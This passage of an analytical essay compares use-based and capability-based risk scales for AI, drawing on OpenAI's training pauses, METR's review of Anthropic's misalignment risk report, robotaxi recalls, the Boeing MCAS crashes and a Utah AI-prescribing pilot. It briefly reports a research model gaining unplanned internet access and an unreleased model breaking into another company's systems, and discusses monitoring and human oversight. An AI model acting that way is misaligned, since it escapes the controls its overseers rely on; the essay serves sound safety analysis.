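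OpenAI changed its own rules sooner. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra and was pausing work on the model. Later that month it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

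OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages, which are research, use by staff and release. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. The safeguards depend on where the model is and who can access it, as well as on its abilities. This brings back some of the reasoning behind use-based scales.

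OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because the way new abilities emerge makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

### What a capability test leaves out

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that capability evaluations are displacing established safety requirements and weakening the limits on risk. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry.

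Like Diemert and Weber, Khlaaf and Myers West hold that safety depends on context, whereas a capability evaluation measures what a model can do in general. They contrast such evaluations with aviation, where an authority approves a particular design against requirements for that type of aircraft. Nobody certifies vehicles in general, and they likewise see no reason to trust a model with military targeting because it solves puzzles well.

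Capability thresholds can miss the risks of incompetent models. A model that translates Arabic badly may have no dangerous abilities, so a capability scale would give it the lowest level. But if an army uses the translations to choose targets, the errors can kill civilians. Khlaaf and Myers West point to the Israeli military's use of general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, despite evidence that the models are inaccurate in Arabic.

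They also object to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and society's representatives should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. AI companies write their own thresholds, often without such numbers. An assessor cannot check a claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but can check a system against SIL 3, which allows at most one failure in 1,000 demands.

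This can be harder to notice when weaker methods have familiar names. A conventional safety case shows that a system meets an existing target, but Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to set a target. An official who sees the term "safety case" may assume that the work was as rigorous as usual.

Part of the paper's argument is out of date. It dismissed dangerous capabilities as speculative and impossible to verify, which is hard to maintain now that an unreleased model has broken into another company's systems. Legislators have also since defined catastrophic harm, so developers no longer define it entirely by themselves. But the state definitions still don't set a permitted rate for such harm, and Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a capability evaluation can't replace a safety assessment of a particular use. An army can do both, measuring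 a model's abilities and still applying its normal standards to the targeting system. The danger is that buyers will mistake a low capability rating for evidence of safety.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows how much a risk judgment can depend on capability. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims the company did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

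This supports measuring capability, since limited abilities were the main reason for the low estimate. But if the next model is much more capable, Anthropic will need better evidence about safeguards and alignment to justify the same conclusion, and METR did not find that evidence in the report.

### One model in a hospital and a laboratory

Suppose a developer has a general-purpose model that can by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems, and a hospital uses it to suggest which emergency patients a doctor should see first.

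The triage aid probably belongs at level 4 of the German pyramid. Patients' lives are at stake, nobody can reverse a fatal delay, and a nurse with a full waiting room may have little time to question its suggestions. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. The model is Critical on OpenAI's capability scale, but only because of the harm it could do to computers.

Now suppose the developer keeps the model for research, so the hospital never gets it. There is no application to grade on the pyramid, and the AI Act may exempt the research altogether. The model is still Critical on the capability scale, so the developer needs safeguards during development.

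A weaker model, with no dangerous abilities, gives the opposite result in the hospital:

| Model and situation | Level by use | Level by capability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, triage aid | Level 4 on the pyramid; high-risk under the AI Act | Critical |
| Strong model, research only | No application to grade; possibly exempt from the Act | Critical |
| Weak model, triage aid | Level 4 on the pyramid; high-risk under the AI Act | Below High |
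| Weak model, research only | No application to grade; possibly exempt from the Act | Below High |

Judging by use misses the danger from the strong model in the laboratory, and judging by capability misses the danger to patients from the weak model in the hospital.

The triage aid's mistakes could cause many deaths at the hospital without reaching a legal threshold for catastrophe. If the hospital sees 200 emergency patients a day and the aid makes a dangerous mistake with one in 1,000, it will make 73 such mistakes a year. If one in ten is fatal, about seven patients will die each year. These are separate incidents, so they would never meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, even if many hospitals used the same model.

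Even when both methods assign the strong model a high level, they require different work. Safeguards against cyberattacks will not reveal that the triage aid ranks women with heart attacks too low. Tests on patient records could reveal this, but they will not show whether the model can break out of the hospital's network.

A regulator can require both kinds of work, and the AI Act is designed to do so for products on the market. If a triage aid runs on a model above the computing threshold, the model's developer must address systemic risk and the maker of the triage aid must meet the high-risk requirements. While the model is still in the laboratory, there is no triage aid maker to meet the high-risk requirements, and the dispute over the research exemption leaves it uncertain whether the developer must already address systemic risk.

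## Can new hazards be found before a level is assigned?

Whether assessors grade a system by its use or by its abilities, they can grade only the dangers that someone has identified. Driverless cars are a useful test of whether dangers can be foreseen, because their makers must file public reports when they recall vehicles, and some of those reports explain in detail what went wrong.

### How engineers look for hazards

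The hazard and operability study, which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, is one of the oldest methods of finding hazards. A team combines each function of a system with guide words such as "no", "more", "early", "late" and "other than". For a robotaxi that is meant to pull over after a collision, the team would use "no" to consider a car that stays in traffic, and "early" to consider one that moves off before anyone has checked where the injured people are. The team can think of both hazards without an accident record, but someone has to be willing to ask questions that seem silly.

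System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from Leveson's work, starts with a diagram of who or what controls what. For a robotaxi, the diagram includes the driving software and the remote staff who advise it. Analysts take each command and ask whether it could be dangerous if:

- nobody gives it;
- someone gives it in the wrong circumstances;
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
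- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

They then ask why a controller would do this. Often its model of the situation is wrong. For example, "pull over" is a dangerous command when a person is under the car, but the software may still give it after misclassifying a frontal impact as a side impact.

STPA can produce a very large number of scenarios, which helps with coverage. But Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that only a small portion of them will be rare cases at the edge of what the system can handle. Developers therefore also search for dangerous scenarios automatically, usually in simulation. ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. Developers test the known unsafe scenarios and search for the unknown unsafe ones so that these become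 known and can be fixed.

Nuclear engineers avoid some of this searching by choosing design basis events. They might assume that the largest cooling pipe breaks suddenly just as one safety component fails, then show that the plant survives. They do not have to list every reason the pipe might break. The weakness is that they may choose too mild an event. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was more than twice as high as the one the plant's owner had planned for.

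A robotaxi company could use the same idea by assuming that a person may be under the car after any impact, and requiring the car to stay still until someone has checked. For a general-purpose AI model, the assumed event might be that the model gains internet access and nobody notices for a day. Bloomfield and Rushby's doubt still applies, since nobody knows how many such events would be enough.

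Guide words need a function and STPA needs a control structure, and a general-purpose model may have neither when its developer first assesses it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with "aspects" of the system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can reach. Assessors work through these aspects, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. A developer can therefore begin without a specific use to analyse. The method also addresses the complaint that developers test only a few well-known dangers. But people wrote the list of aspects and may omit some, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety.

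### What an AI search found

These methods are hard to compare by counting hazards, because one team may list "car moves when it should stay still" once while another splits it into twenty situations. Hodge and colleagues avoided this problem by counting failures in a simulator.

Their robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. They had already trained it by trial and reward on 15 million random layouts. One language model then proposed new layouts and a second criticised them. The simulator results were fed back into the process, which either varied a layout that had caused trouble or tried something different. The whole process ran on a laptop. For comparison, they generated two sets of 512 random layouts and ran the robot 50 times on each layout, for a total of 25,600 runs per set.

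The robot succeeded in about 80% to 82% of runs in the random sets. In the AI-generated set, it succeeded less often and had more collisions. In the worst AI-generated layout, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it had 89 collisions in 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of those runs.

Some of that yield probably came from crowded layouts. The AI usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles. The random layouts had 1 to 20 tiles, and as few as 1 or 5 obstacles. A fairer comparison would have included random layouts with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. The random sets covered more of the possible layouts, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods.

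The search has a more basic limit, because the researchers had decided in advance to count collisions, timeouts and visits to the wrong tile as failures. The AI found new causes of these failures, which is valuable, but it could not find a kind of harm that the simulator did not measure. For example, a robotaxi simulation that scored only crashes would not count blocking a fire engine as a failure.

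### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by the company Cruise and an ordinary car set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco while a woman was crossing the road ahead of them against the signal. The ordinary car struck her at about 22 miles per hour, and she ended up in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events using an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

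Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) replied in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that pedestrians being hit and thrown into other lanes is "quite foreseeable". Bloomfield and Rushby doubted that any test set would have included the crash, and they may well be right about the exact sequence. But a hazard list only needs the entry "car moves while a person is trapped under it", which a team could have written without imagining the other car.

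Cruise had come close to writing it. The *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was meant to pull the car over after some collisions and keep it where it was after others, depending partly on the location of the impact. Somebody had evidently recognised that moving could be the wrong response. The software classified the frontal impact as a side impact and wrongly commanded the car to pull over. The investigators found no failed hardware or software, so this was a functional insufficiency. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Waiting briefly for their advice might have prevented the dragging.

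It is less clear whether engineers would have ranked the hazard high. ISO 26262 does not assign an ASIL when nothing has malfunctioned, but we can still apply its method as an illustration. Severity and controllability would both be 3. Cruise estimated that a collision like this, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 800 to 8,000 years to cover that distance, so exposure would be 0 or 1. The hazard would therefore get no ASIL or only ASIL A.

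If the engineers described the situation more broadly, as "person close to a stopped car", exposure would be 4 and the result would be ASIL D. Both descriptions fit the crash. The level therefore depends heavily on how finely a team divides up situations, and a fine enough division can make every situation look rare. The US military scale avoids this problem because it does not include exposure, and it would give index 1.

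### Waymo's school buses, floods and roadworks

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its robotaxis stopped for these buses and then drove on too early. The software already had a feature to keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a Waymo update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting robotaxi was in the bus's way and drove it on to clear the road.

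Waymo found the cause in October and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November. It reported no collisions. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents in its investigation happened after the updates were finished, and on 6 November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

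That count does not prove that the fix failed, because the faulty update had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was much longer. Waymo also says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But the Austin school district recorded 19 incidents, and The Robot Report notes that five came after Waymo had assured the district that its software updates would solve the problem.

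At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The hazard was the same, but correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented this incident.

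Two recalls in 2026 concerned other hazards. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The software evidently had a category for such water, so its designers had foreseen the danger, but the car responded to it wrongly.

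The other recall covered freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April when cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed these events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It began updating the software on 16 June, and all its driverless cars had the new version by 29 June.

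School buses and roadworks were already known dangers for automated cars. In 2024, Koopman and Widen had listed one incident in which a robotaxi drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, and another in which a car with its automation switched on hit a child getting off a school bus.

The table applies the ISO 26262 method to all four hazards, with severity and controllability both set to 3. The exposure classes are rough estimates of how often an ordinary driver meets each situation.

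| Hazard | Sign that people could have named it | Exposure | Illustrative ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car moves with a person underneath | Cruise's software could also stay still after a collision | 0 or 1 if described narrowly, 4 if broadly | None or A; D |
| Car passes a stopped school bus | Traffic law and an earlier injury | 3 | C |
| Car enters a flooded road | The software could detect deep water | 1 or 2 | A or B |
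| Car enters a construction zone | The earlier wet concrete incident | 3 | C |

All four hazards could have been identified in advance, and engineers would probably have given at least two of them a high level. This is good evidence for the existing concepts, but the sample is favourable. A recall report has to describe a defect, so it will rarely include a hazard that nobody can describe. People also had more than a century of experience with driving hazards before robotaxis arrived.

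In three of the cases, the software followed a rule that made sense in other situations, such as clearing the lane after a crash, not holding up a bus or avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A team that reviews one function at a time can miss such conflicts. STPA is better suited to finding them because analysts using it consider commands given in the wrong circumstances, although it is always easier to fit a method to an accident that has already happened.

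### Surprises that no list contains

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that better lists of hazards will not be enough for critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. AI systems typically handle kinds of uncertainty that statistics can represent, but a crisis may go beyond everything their designers assumed. Small faults can spread between networks that depend on one another, and people may understand what caused a crisis only afterwards, or never. On this view, such systems will always produce surprises, even with more advanced AI.

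Their remedy is bounded autonomy, in which people limit what an AI system may do alone according to the task and the consequences of an error. They describe four arrangements:

- The AI acts without routine human involvement, within fixed limits and with a fallback. This suits jobs such as balancing a power grid in milliseconds.
- A person supervises and can interrupt, as in predictive maintenance.
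- A person must approve each important action, as when operators restore service after a failure.
- People set the goals and limits, and make the strategic choices in a crisis.

One system may need several of these at once or have to switch between them. Sharma and Pursiainen accept more autonomy only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. They also acknowledge that people judge badly under stress.

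The paper offers an argument but no data. The robotaxi cases do not support its stronger claim, because the hazard in each case fitted an ordinary model of traffic. A power grid may be different because its failures can spread through connections that no single operator knows about, whereas a car's hazards are mostly visible from the car.

Bounded autonomy still requires a judgement of criticality, because someone has to decide which actions need approval based on how bad an error would be. They can often judge this without knowing how the error would arise. For example, an operator may not know why an AI system would disconnect a city from the grid, but can still be sure that it should not do so without approval. Severity is therefore a sounder basis for limits than likelihood when unforeseen errors are the main concern.

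After the flood, Waymo used a simple form of bounded autonomy. It had no finished software fix, so on the same day it stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. TTNews reports that it also suspended service in San Antonio, where the incident happened. These limits reduced the danger without solving the detection problem, but Waymo imposed them only after a car had driven into the water.

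### When to look again

Waymo's school-bus problem began with an update to a system already on the road. The update changed the evidence that the cars would stay stopped for a school bus, but not how critical it was to stop, since a child could be killed either way. After most updates, engineers therefore need to renew the evidence and check for new hazards more than they need to recalculate the level.

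Repeating the whole analysis for every release would be slow and might discourage useful fixes. Developers can repeat less of it if the hazard list records which components and assumptions each hazard depends on. Waymo's rule for school buses depended on whether the software calculated that the car was in the way, which in turn depended on its predictions of what others would do. With those dependencies recorded, a change to the prediction method would have flagged the school-bus hazard for retesting.

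A new use or wider permissions can change a system's level. Suppose a hospital program that only suggests drug doses has index 3 on the US military scale. If the hospital then lets it set the dose on a pump, with a nurse who has time to intervene, it moves to index 1, even if the code stays the same. Moving a vehicle to a new city can have a similar effect under ISO 26262, because a flooded road may be exposure 1 in a dry place and 2 or more where flash floods are frequent.

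Assessors can write these conditions down as expiry terms when they assign the level. A level might lapse if the system gets access to the internet, starts driving on freeways or no longer has a person checking its output. Wisakanto and colleagues criticize current AI assessments for often failing to document their assumptions, although a single false one may invalidate the whole assessment. Writing an assumption as an expiry term lets someone watch for when it stops being true.

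Some terms can be numerical. Suppose a company assumes that its cars will wrongly pass a school bus at most once in 10 million miles. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, so a fleet driving that much should average at most one such event every five weeks. At that rate, if events are independent, two or more would occur in the same week by chance about once a year, and three or more about once in 17 years. The company could investigate after two events in a week and suspend the relevant driving after three.

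Waymo received 12 citations for this behaviour in just over seven weeks, so at least one week had two or more. Its engineers noticed the rising rate. They decided on a fix on 30 October, more than five weeks after the first known event, and the last car received it on 17 November. A trigger agreed in advance might not have produced a faster fix, but Waymo would have found it harder to keep driving near schools in the meantime.

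Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties. Changes that a provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications, even if the system keeps learning while in use. In the United States, makers of medical devices can similarly ask the regulator to authorise a plan of future changes.

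These rules work best for a visible change, such as a new purpose, and would have worked less well for an update like Waymo's. Its engineers presumably expected better predictions and no change in how the cars behaved around school buses. Under a rule like the AI Act's, they could have concluded in good faith that the update did not affect compliance. The new assessment is meant to determine whether an update affects compliance, so a company that has not done one may not know that it needs one. A list of components whose replacement always requires retesting would be cruder but harder to misapply.

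### Scoring the lists

Companies could settle much of the argument over whether new hazards can be found in advance by registering their hazard lists before deployment. An independent body would keep each dated list, including the level assigned to each hazard. After an incident, reviewers would record whether the hazard was listed and whether its level was high enough. A missing hazard would be evidence of a poor search, and too low a level would be evidence of a problem with the scale or how people applied it.

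The body would need rules against vague entries. An entry such as "car causes harm" would cover every accident but help nobody, so each entry should be specific enough for an engineer to write a test or set a limit from it. Reviewers should also describe each incident before they see the list, so that they aren't tempted to stretch an entry to fit.

If 59 incidents in a row were all on the list, and they were a fair sample, one could be 95% confident that the list covered at least 95% of incidents of that kind. Robotaxi fleets could reach that number fairly soon if near misses counted. Developers of frontier AI models would take longer, and a good score on common incidents would be little evidence that the list covered a catastrophe that had never happened. But teams could still compare methods by analysing the same model before release, one with STPA, one with the aspects method and one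 with the developer's usual method. Later incidents would show which team had missed the most.

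## What happens when no person can step in?

A team can identify a hazard and still rate it too low because it expects someone to prevent the harm. Boeing had identified the hazard that later led to two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, but rated it only "major" because it assumed the pilots would respond quickly and correctly.

ISO 26262 explicitly accounts for human intervention in its controllability class, as does the US military scale in its control category. The aviation scale includes it in the severity class, because engineers judge how severe a failure is after assuming what the crew will do about it. This makes the assumption about the crew's ability harder to question than a separate controllability score would be.

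### One sensor and three seconds

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the plane's nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, explains how it worked. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

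Boeing identified two hazards from MCAS acting when it should not in normal flight. It classified both as major, a class that covers reduced control or extra work for the crew, but not the loss of the aeroplane. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with ordinary control movements, trim away the extra force on the controls at once and follow memorised procedures. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing also assumed pilots could respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, a figure that AirlineRatings traced to FAA guidance.

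Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, where engineers moved the tail as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the controls getting heavier and watch the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off other warnings. These included the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings may stop producing enough lift, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed.

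During development, Boeing raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), found that this allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified. After revising MCAS in 2016, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard and kept the classification. Boeing told the NTSB that the simulator tests covered movement up to the system's limit, but AirlineRatings reported that the investigators found no test of the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, or of repeated activations.

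The major rating also exempted Boeing from two analyses that could have drawn attention to the sensor. One examines the effects of each part failing, and the other works back from a bad outcome to its possible causes. According to the Indonesian findings reproduced by AirInsight, manufacturers needed these analyses only for hazardous or catastrophic conditions. The FAA's ban on single failures that lead to catastrophe did not stop the design either, because nobody had rated this failure as catastrophic. MCAS could therefore rely on one sensor and, according to the investigators' conclusions on Aviation Safety Network, still meet all the certification requirements.

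### Three crews with the same fault

On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's stick shaker went off during take-off, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots raised it again, and about five seconds later MCAS restarted. The crew briefly extended the flaps, and after they retracted them again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few inputs, and the aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

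On the aeroplane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. After MCAS activated several times, the captain switched off the electric trim it used to move the tail. He switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots to switch off the electric trim in this situation and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than its counterpart. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the trim, but the tail was still pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have switched the trim back on. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

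The major rating depended on pilots almost never failing to handle the fault. Under the FAA's current figures, a major condition may occur once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one only once in a billion. If a fault occurs as often as the first figure allows and destroys the aeroplane whenever the crew fails to cope, crews can fail only once in 10,000 faults without exceeding the second figure. A machine that reliable would be at the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Nobody had measured whether pilots were. Two of these three crews failed, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of one in 10,000, even though three flights are a tiny sample and came to light because of the crashes.

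### Whether the scale failed or Boeing misapplied it

There is a good case that Boeing misapplied the scale. US rules already required manufacturers to analyse the warnings a crew would receive and the action it would need to take. The FAA's guidance let them assume the crew would respond correctly only if, among other conditions, they had designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. Anyone who knew the aeroplane's systems could have worked out that a false sensor reading would set off several alerts at once. FAA researchers had warned in 1996 that secondary alerts could make the main failure hard to identify. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's view of the crashes as a lapse in the existing process.

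But Boeing's assumptions followed the industry guidelines of the time, as the Indonesian investigators acknowledged, and the FAA accepted them. The NTSB found that the guidance did not clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once, and was concerned that manufacturers might have assessed other aeroplanes in the same way. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had reported that no method existed for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design. A competent team could therefore have followed the guidance and still rated the hazard as major.

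The severity classes were sound, since nobody disputes that losing control of an airliner is catastrophic, but the rule for crediting the crew's response was weak. Boeing used an untested assumption about that response to justify a lower class, which removed the analyses most likely to expose the assumption. A better rule would require manufacturers to classify the hazard as if nobody responded, complete the analysis for that class, and only then consider how much credit to give the crew.

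In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the assumptions behind the certification differed from what the crews had faced. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can act on an aeroplane's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA's 2024 guidance, which replaced a 1988 version, still treats the crew's response as a yes-or-no judgement, so manufacturers don't have to show how often crews succeed.

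### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

The MAX crews knew that something was wrong but had trouble working out what. People who supervise AI often don't notice that something is wrong, because the output looks normal. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. A doctor may accept a wrong recommendation from software when she would have rejected it from a colleague, or overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm.

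Better AI can make human review less effective. A reviewer who has found no mistakes in six months has much less reason to keep looking than one who finds a mistake every morning. Suppose an AI system improves from one error in 100 cases to one in 1,000, and its reviewer, now less alert, catches 50% of the errors instead of 90%. Undetected errors fall from one in 1,000 cases to one in 2,000, so a tenfold improvement in the AI only halves the errors that get through. A company that still assumed a 90% catch rate would underestimate these remaining errors by a factor of five.

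Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, show how a designer could look for such problems before building a system. They imagine an AI that helps air traffic controllers decide the order in which aircraft land. They based this on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that was short of fuel. In their example, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land and the AI recommends a new order, but the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. The controller may follow it anyway, or may ignore it and, after this has happened a few times, stop looking at the AI's advice altogether.

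In both cases a person is still formally in charge, so a scale based only on whether someone can intervene would give them the same credit as a controller who checks each recommendation. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept the AI's advice. This is sensible, though a high acceptance rate could also mean the advice is good. Their example is illustrative and includes no experimental data, so it shows how supervision can fail but not how often it does.

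Reaction time sets a harder limit on human intervention. To prevent an accident, a person has to notice the problem, identify it, choose a response and carry it out in time for the machine to respond before the harm occurs. A car at 65 miles per hour covers almost 290 feet in three seconds. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected within five seconds but were too late to keep the car from moving.

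More time does not guarantee a better decision. The Waymo robotaxi in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove on because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Remote staff can also get more requests than they can handle, as happened in San Francisco when many robotaxis needed help at once. Credit for human control should therefore account for the errors people introduce as well as the ones they catch.

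### Withdrawing the doctor in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a fixed list of treatments. It can prescribe only products applied to the skin and does not treat severe acne. Physicians do less of the checking as the system builds a record. The table shows the stages described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) and a calculation of how much serious harm could go unnoticed.

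| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Rate of serious harm still possible after a clean record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | Up to 3 in 100 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Up to 6 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Later patients | Physicians review a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Depends on the number of patients |

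ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly sampling in the third. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state.

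The agreement target should catch a poor system. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The target is less useful for catching rare and dangerous errors, because it counts a disagreement over two similar creams the same as a prescription that could seriously harm the patient.

Automation bias could also inflate the agreement rate. A second physician protects somewhat against one person's carelessness, but both must see the AI's prescription to approve it. A stronger test would have each physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Nolla reported that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases, but this would be better evidence if they had made their own choices first.

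The requirement for no serious adverse events is a weak test of the AI in the first stage, because a clean record would also reflect the work of two physicians who can stop a bad prescription. The second stage is more informative because the AI acts alone, but 500 patients are too few to reliably reveal rare harms. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no such case in the second stage. This stage could also miss a harm that took many months to appear.

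A review after the fact can't stop the first patient from using the wrong treatment, though it can help the next one. In the third stage, physicians may not see a mistake unless the patient complains or has a side effect. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contained unnoticed errors, a 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, objected that human review in earlier Utah pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

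The low severity of the possible harm is a better reason to accept the Nolla pilot than the pilot's early record. If a bad reaction to an acne cream counts as marginal on the US military scale, removing physicians' prior approval raises the system's criticality only from index 4 to index 3. With a drug whose misuse could kill, the same change would raise it from index 2 to index 1. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output, which gives the company a reason to keep looking for errors after the reviews become less frequent.

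Utah has asked for more evidence where mistakes could do more damage. Legion, another company, has an AI that renews prescriptions and must pass patients to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality or mania. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review the AI's first 250 requests in advance and agree with it on more than 98% of them, then review another 1,000 afterwards and agree on more than 99%. But even 1,000 requests without serious harm would not rule out a serious harm rate of up to three in 1,000.

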